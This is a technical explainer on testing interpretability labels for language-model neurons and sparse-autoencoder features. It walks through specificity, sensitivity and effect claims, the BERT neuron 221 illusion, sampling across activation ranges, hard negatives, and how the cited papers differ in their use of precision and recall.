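# Validating feature labels beyond top-activating examples

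## What a feature label claims, and how top-activating examples mislead

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network by dividing it into parts and describing in words what each part does. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token in a given context. A neuron fires, or is active, when its activation is above zero, and it fires strongly when its activation is large.

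Neurons would be the natural thing to label, but many of them respond to things that have nothing in common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so several properties have to share each neuron. (Superposition is not the only possible cause. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons also come out polysemantic when the network's own directions do not overlap at all but lie at an angle to the neurons.)

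A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate two-layer network meant to undo the sharing. It takes the vector x of activations at one token and rewrites it as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is the strength of feature i on that token. The sum normally has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any one token, either through a penalty on their total or, in the TopK variant, by keeping only the k largest and discarding the rest. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a run that drew 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million features on GPT-4. The word "feature" serves for a neuron and for an SAE coordinate alike, since people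 label both in the same way.

Researchers usually label a feature by running the model over a large corpus and recording the feature's activation at every token. They keep the ten or twenty texts with the highest values, mark the tokens where the feature fired, and ask a reader what the texts have in common. In an example from the research group EleutherAI, the marked phrases in three snippets are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and most readers would write "idioms" without much thought. The reader can also be a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 this way in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that an open model could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300.

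*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, still follows this routine almost exactly. It goes from top-activating examples to a short summary of the evidence to a candidate label, and treats the label as an anchor for the reader, not a definitive name. But its cross-check compares the label with the strongest activation contexts, the same kind of evidence that produced it, so agreement was close to guaranteed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the sounder rule of treating any such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it on different evidence.

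### Three claims in one label

Testing a feature label requires knowing what it predicts, and a label of two or three words leaves that open. Bricken and colleagues labeled one of their SAE features "Arabic script" and distinguished several things they wanted to show about it, three of which concern the label itself. The specificity claim is that Arabic script is usually present when the feature fires. The sensitivity claim is that the feature usually fires when Arabic script is present. The effect claim is that the feature has the appropriate downstream effect, so raising its activation while the model runs should make Arabic script appear in the output.

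| Claim | What it predicts | What counts against it | Check that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The concept is there whenever the feature fires | A text that fires the feature and lacks the concept | Draw activating texts of every strength and judge whether each contains the concept |
| Sensitivity | The feature fires whenever the concept is there | A text that contains the concept and leaves the feature silent | Find or write texts containing the concept, with hard negatives among them, and run the model on them |
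| Effect | Raising the feature produces the concept | Altered output in which the concept does not appear | Steer the feature and read what the model writes |

Blinded human raters or a model can do the judging in the first two rows. They can judge the third row only if they also see what the feature does to the output.

None of these claims implies another. If any feature of an English-language model is labeled "English text", the specificity claim holds almost perfectly, because nearly everything in the corpus is English, but the sensitivity claim fails almost completely. A label that quotes one exact sentence on which the feature fires has the opposite problem, because the feature fires whenever that sentence appears but also on much other text. A high score for either claim alone is therefore weak evidence that the label is accurate.

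Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, combine specificity and sensitivity into one condition. A label E is correct for a neuron a if, for every test input q, a(q) > 0 exactly when q is in the set of strings that E describes. Defining that set requires decisions about what the label means. In their example "years between 2000 and 2003", they had to decide whether to include 2000 and 2003, and chose to include both.

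Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn from the roughly 1,700 that scored best on Bills and colleagues' own measure. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings its label described, and the label described half of the strings that made the neuron fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons causally represented the labelled concepts.

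Their terms, and those of several other papers, are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues and EleutherAI all treat the label as a classifier that predicts whether the feature will fire, and report its precision and recall. The label's precision is then the feature's sensitivity, the share of texts picked out by the label on which the feature fires. The label's recall is the feature's specificity, the share of texts on which the feature fires that the label picks out. "Specificity" in this literature also differs from the medical statistic of the same name, which is the share of negatives that a test correctly identifies. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand will score very high by the medical definition, whatever it fires on.

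Top-activating examples give evidence about specificity, but only at the top of the activation range. They give no evidence about sensitivity, since every text in the list is one where the feature fired. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes features of TopK SAEs that look interpretable on their top examples but stop firing when the same content is reworded. These failures are concentrated among rare features and near the selection cut-off. This is to be expected, because a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features at each token, so a rewording that strengthens another feature can switch the original one off. The strongest examples tend to be furthest from the cut-off, so they are a poor place to look for the problem.

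Top-activating examples provide even less evidence about a feature's effect on the model's output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but whose main effect is to make the model write "based on" or "the basis of". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found through steering that labels written from activating inputs miss such effects.

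### The "don't stop" feature

A neuron from the project of Bills and colleagues makes the difference between the claims concrete. Their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues describe it a year later: the feature fires at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop", and a label covering every instance of "stop" still gets a high score. (EleutherAI's retelling has "won't" where Gao and colleagues have "can't". Nothing hangs on it.)

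To see what is wrong with that label, suppose a corpus contains the word "stop" 1,000 times: 60 after "don't", 40 after "can't" and 900 elsewhere, as in "bus stop" or "stop the car". Suppose also that the feature fires only on the first two groups.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" (too broad) | 100 of 100 = 1.00 | 100 of 1,000 = 0.10 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" (too narrow) | 60 of 100 = 0.60 | 60 of 60 = 1.00 |
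| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" | 100 of 100 = 1.00 | 100 of 100 = 1.00 |

The broad label passes any test made only of texts on which the feature fires. Catching its error requires a hard negative such as "the bus stop", a text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. Few random texts contain "stop", which is how the label kept its high score. According to Huang and colleagues, the scoring set for each neuron held five top-activating texts and five random ones. Tests built from the narrow label, such as asking someone to write sentences with "don't stop" in them, will never show that it is too narrow. That requires going back to the texts on which the feature fired and finding "can't stop" among them.

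The same list of top examples can lead to both mistakes. If all twenty texts contain "stop" and the list includes no "stop" on which the feature didn't fire, a reader has no reason to mention the word before it, and the label will be too broad. If the feature fires slightly harder after "don't" than after "can't", all twenty texts may read "don't stop", and even a careful reader will write a narrow label that leaves out two activations in five. EleutherAI found that labels written from the top examples alone were narrow in this way and failed to describe the rest of the activation range. Gao and colleagues worry more about overly broad labels, a problem they expect to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

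*SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on training models to write better labels, gives an example of an overly broad label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, described one feature as web development instructions, but texts generated from that description didn't activate it. The paper's own label names the Dart programming language, with objects such as the package "flutter", and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. This is one of two cases selected to show the method at its best, so it isn't evidence of how common such labels are. But it shows that a label can name roughly the right subject and still be far off. People use Dart to build web applications, so someone skimming the top examples could easily have stopped at web development.

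The harm from this mistake depends on how the label is used. When the feature doesn't fire, someone monitoring a model with the broad label will conclude that "stop" did not occur, and in the invented corpus they will be wrong 900 times. With the narrow label, they will see the feature fire on "can't stop" and dismiss it as noise.

For the effect claim, we can't even predict from the activation pattern what raising the feature would do. The feature fires on the token "stop", when the phrase "don't stop" is already complete, and the model then predicts the next token. Raising the feature might produce more talk of stopping, or it might produce whatever usually follows "don't stop" in the training text, and we would need an experiment to find out which.

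### Neuron 221 in BERT

The worry about top-activating examples is older than the wide use of SAEs on language models. It goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer holds at a special token standing for the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron and sorted the sentences by their values at that position.

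On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs: "Angel" by Eric Clapton, a Johnny Cash song, and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. These examples suggest the label "song titles" or "questions about the meaning of a lyric". On the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron in the same unmodified model opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. On the novels, they described people taking things out of containers, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each corpus suggests a clear label, but the three labels have almost nothing in common.

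To test whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators whether each set of ten sentences shared a pattern. Some sets held the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the top-activating sentences for a random direction, meaning a random mixture of all 768 numbers instead of just one. The rest held sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

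| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern (mean, of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| By chance | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The patterns are real in the sense that two people see them and chance seldom produces them. But they are unstable across the four corpora, where the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The samples are small, with five to eight neurons from each corpus, and the novels differed from the other corpora in that both annotators saw a pattern for only three of six neurons. The counts by corpus add up to exactly 25, so it is unclear how many neurons the annotators saw in more than one corpus, and therefore how reliable the average is, though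 the main finding does not depend on it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers its own small region of possible English. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using the 768 numbers that represent the sentence. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus, and need not be similar across corpora.

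That explains why the patterns change, but not why there are patterns at all. For that, they point to local coherence. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours, and neighbours share a topic whether or not the direction represents anything. They measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The match was better for directions that annotators had found meaningful than for the others (0.026 against 0.010 on the overlap score, p = 0.0004). Both values are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the result supports local coherence as an explanation but doesn't show that it is the full explanation.

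The last cause is that some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. Their rates ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

BERT's neurons still encode something stable. The same paper looked for words whose frequency rises or falls steadily from the lowest fifth of a neuron's values to the highest. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.9% showed it in all four corpora, far more than would do so by chance in all four. The words that did so most often were quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "are". These patterns look nothing like the labels annotators wrote from the top ten examples, which were more like "military conflict" or "school exam questions".

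### Why the random directions matter

The top sentences for random directions in BERT showed a pattern as often as those for neurons did, and the patterns were about as strong. Unlike a neuron, which is part of the model, a random direction is a list of numbers that the experimenter drew, and nothing in BERT's training singled it out.

A convincing label should therefore be compared with what random directions produce, rather than with sentences drawn by chance. The 80% rate isn't specific to neurons, because sorting the sentences, taking the top ten and looking for a theme turns one up just as often for random directions. Finding a clear theme in the top examples therefore doesn't yet tell us anything about this feature in particular.

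BERT's sentence vectors may be a special case, because every sentence has some value along every direction, whereas an SAE feature is zero on almost all tokens and training chose its direction. Bricken and colleagues have some evidence that this difference matters. When they trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights shuffled, the features that responded to more than a single token mostly made no sense to them. But Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The difference may matter for some SAEs and some tests, which is a reason to run the random control on the SAE at hand.

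### Why the strongest examples look alike

If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a corpus of ten million tokens will contain 10,000 activations. The twenty strongest are 0.2% of these, chosen for being extreme. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint in *CoSy* about vision models, where people often judge a neuron's label against the images that activate it most. They argue that this tests whether the label fits those images, which come from the far tail of the distribution and may not represent what the neuron does the rest of the time.

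The top-activating examples are also likely to share properties that the other examples lack. An activation is the sum of many small contributions, and it is highest where nearly all of them occur together. For a feature that responds to "stop" after a negation, an exclamation mark, a line break and the word "believing" nearby might each add a little to the activation. The top twenty examples would then be song lyrics, and a reader would conclude that the feature represents song lyrics. Texts with the negation but none of the extras would still activate the feature, but too weakly to make the list.

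A list of top-activating examples may show only one of a feature's several meanings. If one meaning reaches an activation of 8 and another stops at 5, the top twenty examples can all show the first, even when the second accounts for most of the activations. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples and show their other meanings further down. They consider the heavy reliance on top examples a weakness of their own earlier work. SAE features have a milder form of this problem. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature of a news classifier whose strongest texts are about nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones include troops going to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature responds at lower activations to a "shuttle" unrelated to space and to "Enterprise" as the name of the aircraft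 carrier rather than the Space Shuttle.

The corpus also limits what can appear in the list, and a few odd texts can fill much of it. Among the Quora questions, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of top-ten places, and one garbled question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. If several neurons all seem to respond to nested quotation marks, a handful of sentences may be the reason. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of sentences, and again when they left out 10%.

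Bricken and colleagues argue that getting the strong activations right matters most, because larger activations change the model's predictions more. In their one-layer model, this follows almost directly from the architecture, since a feature's effect on the output is close to linear in its activation. For deeper models, they say, it rests on conjecture and heuristic argument. Weak activations still affect how far a label can be trusted, as their Arabic feature shows. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when the activation is above 5. Even 25% is almost two hundred times the base rate, so the weak activations are not pure noise. But anyone who treats every non-zero activation as a sign of Arabic script will be wrong three times in four at the bottom of the range, and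 the top examples don't show this. For this feature, the evidence supports the label "Arabic script, when the activation is above 5" rather than just "Arabic script".

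## Drawing test examples from the whole activation range

A fair test of a label needs texts on which the feature fires weakly as well as strongly, and texts on which it doesn't fire at all. Researchers differ in the details, but the procedure usually has six steps:

1. Choose one or more corpora and split the documents into a writing set and a test set.
2. Run the model over both sets and record the feature's activation at every token.
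3. Rank the non-zero activations by strength.
4. Cut the ranking into bins.
5. Draw the same number of texts from each bin, using the writing set for the label and the test set for the test.
6. Add texts from the test set on which the feature stays at zero throughout.

### The corpus and the held-out texts

The corpus has to be large because many features rarely fire. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran Google's open model Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of web text, in 256-token pieces, and recorded the activations of SAEs with 131,000 features per layer. In an average layer, 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Their procedure uses 40 activating texts to write a label and 100 to test it, so a feature with 200 activations has barely enough, and may have too few if several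 activations occur in the same text.

Different text can change these numbers a lot. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of the features never fired. With longer passages of 1,024 tokens, the share that never fired also fell, to 5%. A feature that looks dead or too rare to test may fire often enough on other text or with more context.

Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer excerpts of 32 tokens, and they expect this to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. They also discarded activations on the token that marks the start of a text, because these SAEs were not trained on it.

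The excerpts used to write a label and those used to test it should come from different documents. Two excerpts from the same article share a subject, names and style, so a label written from one will tend to fit the other regardless of what the feature responds to. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, wrote their labels from one set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on another. Each set had about 500,000 tokens and came from outside the SAE's training sample. A feature must fire about once in 10,000 tokens to yield 50 test examples from a set of that size.

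Held-out texts from the same corpus don't guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. A label about the meaning of songs would probably fit new Quora questions as well as it fitted the old ones and fail only on Wikipedia passages or novels, so catching the error requires a second corpus. Paulo and colleagues found similar median detection scores on two corpora, 0.74 on the web text and 0.76 on the Pile, but they appear to have tested each label on the corpus it was written from. We therefore don't know whether a label from one corpus would hold in the other.

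### Equal counts or equal widths

Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so the choice of bins determines which activations the test mostly covers. For example, a hypothetical feature might have 1,000 activations: 700 weak ones below 1 (mean 0.5), 250 middling ones between 1 and 4 (mean 2), and 50 strong ones (mean 6, maximum 10).

Suppose a feature has 1,000 activations, of which 700 are weak, 250 middling and 50 strong. If we divide them into deciles, each bin holds 100 activations. The lowest seven bins contain only weak activations, and the highest combines the 50 strong ones with 50 middling ones. With ten bins of equal width, the lowest holds all 700 weak activations and the other nine share the remaining 300, with perhaps one or two in the highest. Drawing ten texts per bin gives 70 weak examples with deciles and only 10 with equal-width bins.

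Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into 11 intervals of equal width. A rater judged 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, each against a hypothesis about the whole feature. The higher intervals fit the hypothesis better than the lower ones. Equal widths suit this kind of question because they show the activation strength at which a label begins to hold, but they depend on the maximum. If the invented feature had a single outlier activation of 20, every bin would double in width, and the upper five would contain only that activation.

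Deciles don't have this problem. Each holds a tenth of the activations, so a plain average over deciles estimates how often the label fits when the feature fires. But the top decile can mix activations of very different strengths, as it does here, so deciles give less detail about how well the label fits the strongest ones.

Sampling from equal-width bins makes any given strong activation far more likely to enter the test than any given weak one, so an average over the bins needs a correction. Bricken and colleagues made such a correction in an automated test that used 60 nine-token snippets per feature. They took half the snippets from across the activation intervals, then weighted the results to undo the over-representation of tokens on which the feature fires.

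For neurons, researchers must also decide what counts as active. Many neurons have activations above zero on a large share of tokens, so ranking all their non-zero activations would include much of the corpus. Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only when it was among the 32 most active neurons there, or among the 256 most active in another run.

### Labels written from the top and from the whole range

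The choice of texts affects how a label is written as well as how it is tested. To measure this effect, Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for more than 500 features using top-activating texts, a random sample of all activating texts, or a sample spread across the activation quantiles. They tested the labels on 10 texts from each activation decile plus 100 non-activating texts. A scorer read the label and judged either whole texts (detection) or the marked tokens within them (fuzzing). A small embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, also measured how similar each text was to the label.

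| Texts used to write the label | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) | Embedding (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draw from all activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random label as control) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The choice of examples used to write the labels makes little difference to the median scores. The medians for fuzzing and detection differ by two to four points, while the middle half of the features spans about twenty, and the median embedding score is higher with labels from the top examples. With those labels, the scorer was better at rejecting non-activating texts but worse at recognising activating ones, especially in the lower deciles. Accuracy also fell in the lower deciles with the other labels, but by less. The results by decile are more informative than an overall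 score, in which the gain on non-activating texts offsets part of the loss on weak activations.

(Paulo and colleagues call this higher specificity and lower sensitivity, in the medical sense. In the terms used here, the loss in the lower deciles is a loss of specificity.)

A test made only of top-activating texts would have hidden this loss. But part of the advantage of whole-range labels comes from the texts used to write them, which cover the same activation range as the test texts. EleutherAI said of an earlier version of the experiment that matching the two ranges should raise the scores. This advantage is fair if the labels are meant to describe the whole range, but not if they are meant to describe only strong activations.

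Given the texts that most strongly activated one of Paulo and colleagues' features, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Texts from the whole activation range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series, which suggests that the feature responds to the spelling at least as much as to the idea. The detection score rose from 0.74 with the label based on the strongest texts to 0.93 with the label based on the whole range.

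For the other feature, the strongest texts were about food, often leftovers. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which is so vague that it could describe almost any English sentence. That label scored 0.54 on detection, and the food label scored 0.89. On 100 activating and 100 silent texts, 0.89 means 178 correct answers, so the scorer must have classified at least 78 of the activating texts correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the silent ones. Food was therefore a good description well below the top of the range, and the explainer had missed the pattern in the more varied examples.

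Either approach can fail, so it is sensible to write a label each way and test both on the same whole-range set. The higher score will be slightly inflated because it is partly due to luck, so the chosen label needs a final score on fresh texts. Another option is to mix the two sources. EleutherAI tried 20 texts from the strongest 200 with 20 from the whole range, and Delisle and Tan used up to ten top-activating texts with five from each quartile. Adding more texts helps little. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 texts to 0.74 with 40, and was no higher with 60.

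### Texts on which the feature is silent

The easiest non-activating texts to collect are random ones. They expose labels that fit nearly everything, such as "English text", but seldom those that are only somewhat too broad. Paulo and colleagues explain that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text is unlikely to contain the token that the feature responds to. The test then can't distinguish a feature that responds to that token everywhere from one that responds to it only in a particular context.

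In the invented corpus used earlier, the word "stop" appears 900 times without activating the "don't stop" feature. If the corpus has ten million tokens, a random excerpt of 32 tokens has about a 0.3% chance of containing one of these, and about three in four samples of 100 excerpts will contain none. On those samples, the label "the word 'stop'" gets a balanced accuracy of 1.0. If all 100 excerpts instead contain "stop" without activating the feature, the scorer will get every one of them wrong, and the label's balanced accuracy will drop to 0.5.

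One way to find such hard negatives is to search for texts that contain the label's words or are close to it in meaning, and keep those that don't activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests searching with embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. It also suggests replacing an activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, which can show that the feature responds to a particular word rather than to the idea in the label. For example, if the feature fires on "don't stop" but not on "don't halt", the label "urging someone to continue" is wrong. The drawback of searching from the label is that each label gets its own negatives, so two labels for one feature get tests of different difficulty unless the tester pools the texts and uses all of them for both.

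Another way to find negatives starts from the SAE and yields the same ones for every label. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector dᵢ that it adds to the reconstruction. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how similar they are. The tester finds the features most similar to the one under test and collects texts on which they fire and it does not. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that features with similar directions in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet tend to have related meanings. For example, features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A text about Alcatraz on which the bridge feature does not fire is good evidence against the label "San Francisco landmarks", and random sampling would rarely find one. Such texts are needed more for larger SAEs, which can split one feature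 into several. A single San Francisco feature in the paper's SAE with one million features corresponds to eleven features in the one with 34 million.

Features with similar directions often activate together, so the tester must check that the feature under test is inactive on the chosen text. EleutherAI did not address this thoroughly and put its results with neighbouring features in an appendix.

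A scorer can also fail on hard negatives when the label names the right concept. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. In a test of single tokens, these would be hard negatives, and a scorer with the label "Arabic script" would get them wrong because the SAE has spread the concept over several features. Random negatives almost never reveal this problem, and a hard-negative score alone doesn't distinguish it from an overly broad label, so someone has to read the texts that the scorer got wrong.

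### A protocol with both kinds of negative

Delisle and Tan scored labels with both random and hard negatives, so their results show how much the choice of negatives matters. They mainly study massive activations, the very large values that some models produce at a few tokens, and how these distort common measures of SAE quality. For each of eight language models, they selected the 100 SAE features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, and another 100 at random from the active features.

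They set the activation quartile boundaries on the articles used for writing labels and kept the same boundaries for the test articles. For each feature, they drew up to 50 activating texts across the quartiles, 50 random texts on which the feature did not activate, and up to 50 texts on which it did not activate but a feature with a similar decoder direction did. Each text consisted of a target token and up to 32 tokens before it. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each wrote one-sentence labels and scored the other's labels.

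The score is the AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen text that activates the feature above a randomly chosen text that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For the randomly chosen features of the standard SAEs, the average scores over the eight models are as follows, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets.

| Writer and scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
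|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Mistral scores | 0.79 (0.72–0.83) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |
| Mistral writes, Qwen scores | 0.76 (0.70–0.79) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |

The scorer misorders about one pair in five or one in four with random negatives, and nearly one in three with hard negatives. The score falls for every model in both directions, by 0.04 to 0.16. Much of what these labels get right is therefore the general subject of a text, which is enough to tell it from random text but not from related text.

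The choice of negatives can also change a comparison between SAEs. Delisle and Tan propose removing the direction with the most variance from the activations before training the SAE. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral writing the labels, this raises the score of the most important features from 0.59 to 0.70 against random negatives. Against hard negatives, the score stays at 0.62 with Mistral's labels but rises from 0.51 to 0.63 with Qwen's. Testing only against random negatives would therefore make the evidence for the new method look stronger than it is. However, the two SAEs have different features with different neighbours, so their hard negatives are different texts and may not be equally hard.

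All the texts come from Wikipedia, and the test covers one SAE of each type per model. The protocol is still a good template for testing labels, and a tester could extend it to a second corpus without changing anything else.

### Whether weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues doubt that weak activations deserve so much weight. They picked four features with straightforward meanings and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each feature's label fitted about 1,000 of its activations. The labels fitted all the strong activations well, but the fit declined as the activations weakened. They expect very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful". In their experience, rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity at the bottom of the range without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. They also argue, as Bricken and colleagues did, that the largest activations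 affect a model's behaviour most.

Their list of possible reasons for the decline is more useful than the general verdict because the reasons call for different responses. If activation strength expresses confidence that the concept is present, a weak activation on the wrong text reflects reasonable uncertainty, and the label needs no change. If the feature fires weakly on related ideas, as the bridge feature appears to do for other San Francisco landmarks, the label should mention them. Interference between overlapping directions would only add noise. The label may also be slightly wrong, with the error showing mainly at low activations. The average score for the lowest bin is the same in all these cases, so distinguishing them requires reading the texts in that bin.

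Weak activations may also matter because later layers of the model receive them along with the strong ones, and can combine weak activations of many features into a large effect. If so, someone who understands a feature only at high strength and tries to trace a computation through the model won't understand the steps where the feature is weakly active.

The rounding result doesn't rule this out, because a small change in reconstruction error can still involve losing important information. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that reproduced 99.96% of the variance in the activations but missed 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction. Claude 3 Sonnet may not have such a direction, but a more convincing test would set the weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

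For judging a label, how much weight the weak activations deserve depends on what the label is for. Return to the invented feature, and suppose its label fits 20% of the weak activations, 70% of the middling ones and 98% of the strong ones. That makes 140, 175 and 49 activations, or 364 in all. If group g has N activations, with a total strength of A, and the label fits a share p of them, there are two natural averages:

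by count: Σ N·p / Σ N = (140 + 175 + 49) / 1,000 = 36%

by strength: Σ A·p / Σ A = (70 + 350 + 294) / 1,150 = 62%

The total strengths are 350 for the weak group, 500 for the middle group and 300 for the strong group. The second calculation assumes that, within each group, the activations that fit are as strong on average as those that don't.

| Figure | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
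| 98% | The 50 strong activations | When the feature fires strongly, is the concept there? |
| 36% | All 1,000 activations, counted equally | When the feature fires at all, is the concept there? |
| 62% | All 1,000 activations, weighted by strength | How much of the feature's total activation falls on the concept? |

A reader of the top examples would find the 98%, which is the right figure for someone who will act only on strong activations. The 36% applies to a monitor that raises an alarm at any non-zero activation, so nearly two in three of its alarms will be wrong. The 62% is closest to the measure used by Bricken and colleagues, who plotted their Arabic feature's activations weighted by strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. It also estimates how much of the feature's effect on the output comes from examples of the concept, provided the effect is proportional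 to the activation, which is uncertain in models with more than one layer.

A tester who draws 20 texts from each of the three groups and takes a plain average will get 63%, the mean of 20, 70 and 98. This is close to the strength-weighted figure only by coincidence. If the groups held 900, 90 and 10 activations with the same means, the plain average would still be 63%, but the strength-weighted figure would drop to 40% and the count-weighted figure to 25%. A report on a label should therefore give the fit for each bin and the number of activations in it, so readers can calculate the average they need.

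If the monitor uses a cut-off and ignores every activation below 1, the label is right for 224 of the remaining 300 activations, or 75%. But the monitor then also ignores 140 of the 364 activations on which the concept was present, or 38%.

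## Measuring specificity and sensitivity

Specificity, P(concept | active), and sensitivity, P(active | concept), can both be calculated from one table of counts. Suppose a corpus consists of a million short excerpts, or windows. The labelled concept occurs in 150 windows, the feature fires in 100, and both happen in 80.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 80 | 70 | 150 |
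| Concept absent | 20 | 999,830 | 999,850 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The feature is active on 100 windows, and 80 of them contain the concept, so its specificity is 80%. The concept appears in 150 windows in total, so the feature's sensitivity is 80 out of 150, or 53%.

Judging a million windows is impractical, so a tester has to estimate both figures from samples. Specificity is fairly easy to estimate, because running the model shows which windows are active and someone can then judge whether those contain the concept. Sensitivity is harder because only 70 of the silent windows contain the concept, or about one in 14,300, so a random sample of 100 silent windows will almost certainly include none of them. The tester instead has to find or write texts that contain the concept, then check whether the feature fires on them.

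### Precision and recall change places between papers

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the feature as a detector of the concept, which gives the feature above a precision of 80% and a recall of 53%. Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, so they would call 53% the precision and 80% the recall.

| Quantity | Value here | Feature as detector of the concept | Label as predictor of the feature |
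|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 80% | Precision | Recall |
| Sensitivity | 53% | Recall | Precision |

Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" and "specificity" in the medical sense, to describe the scorer. Their "sensitivity" is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts. If the scorer recognises the concept perfectly, their "sensitivity" equals the 80% specificity in the table. Their "specificity" is the share of non-activating texts that the scorer rejects, here 999,830 out of 999,900.

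Anyone comparing numbers from two papers should therefore ignore the names and check which total each count is a share of.

### Base rates

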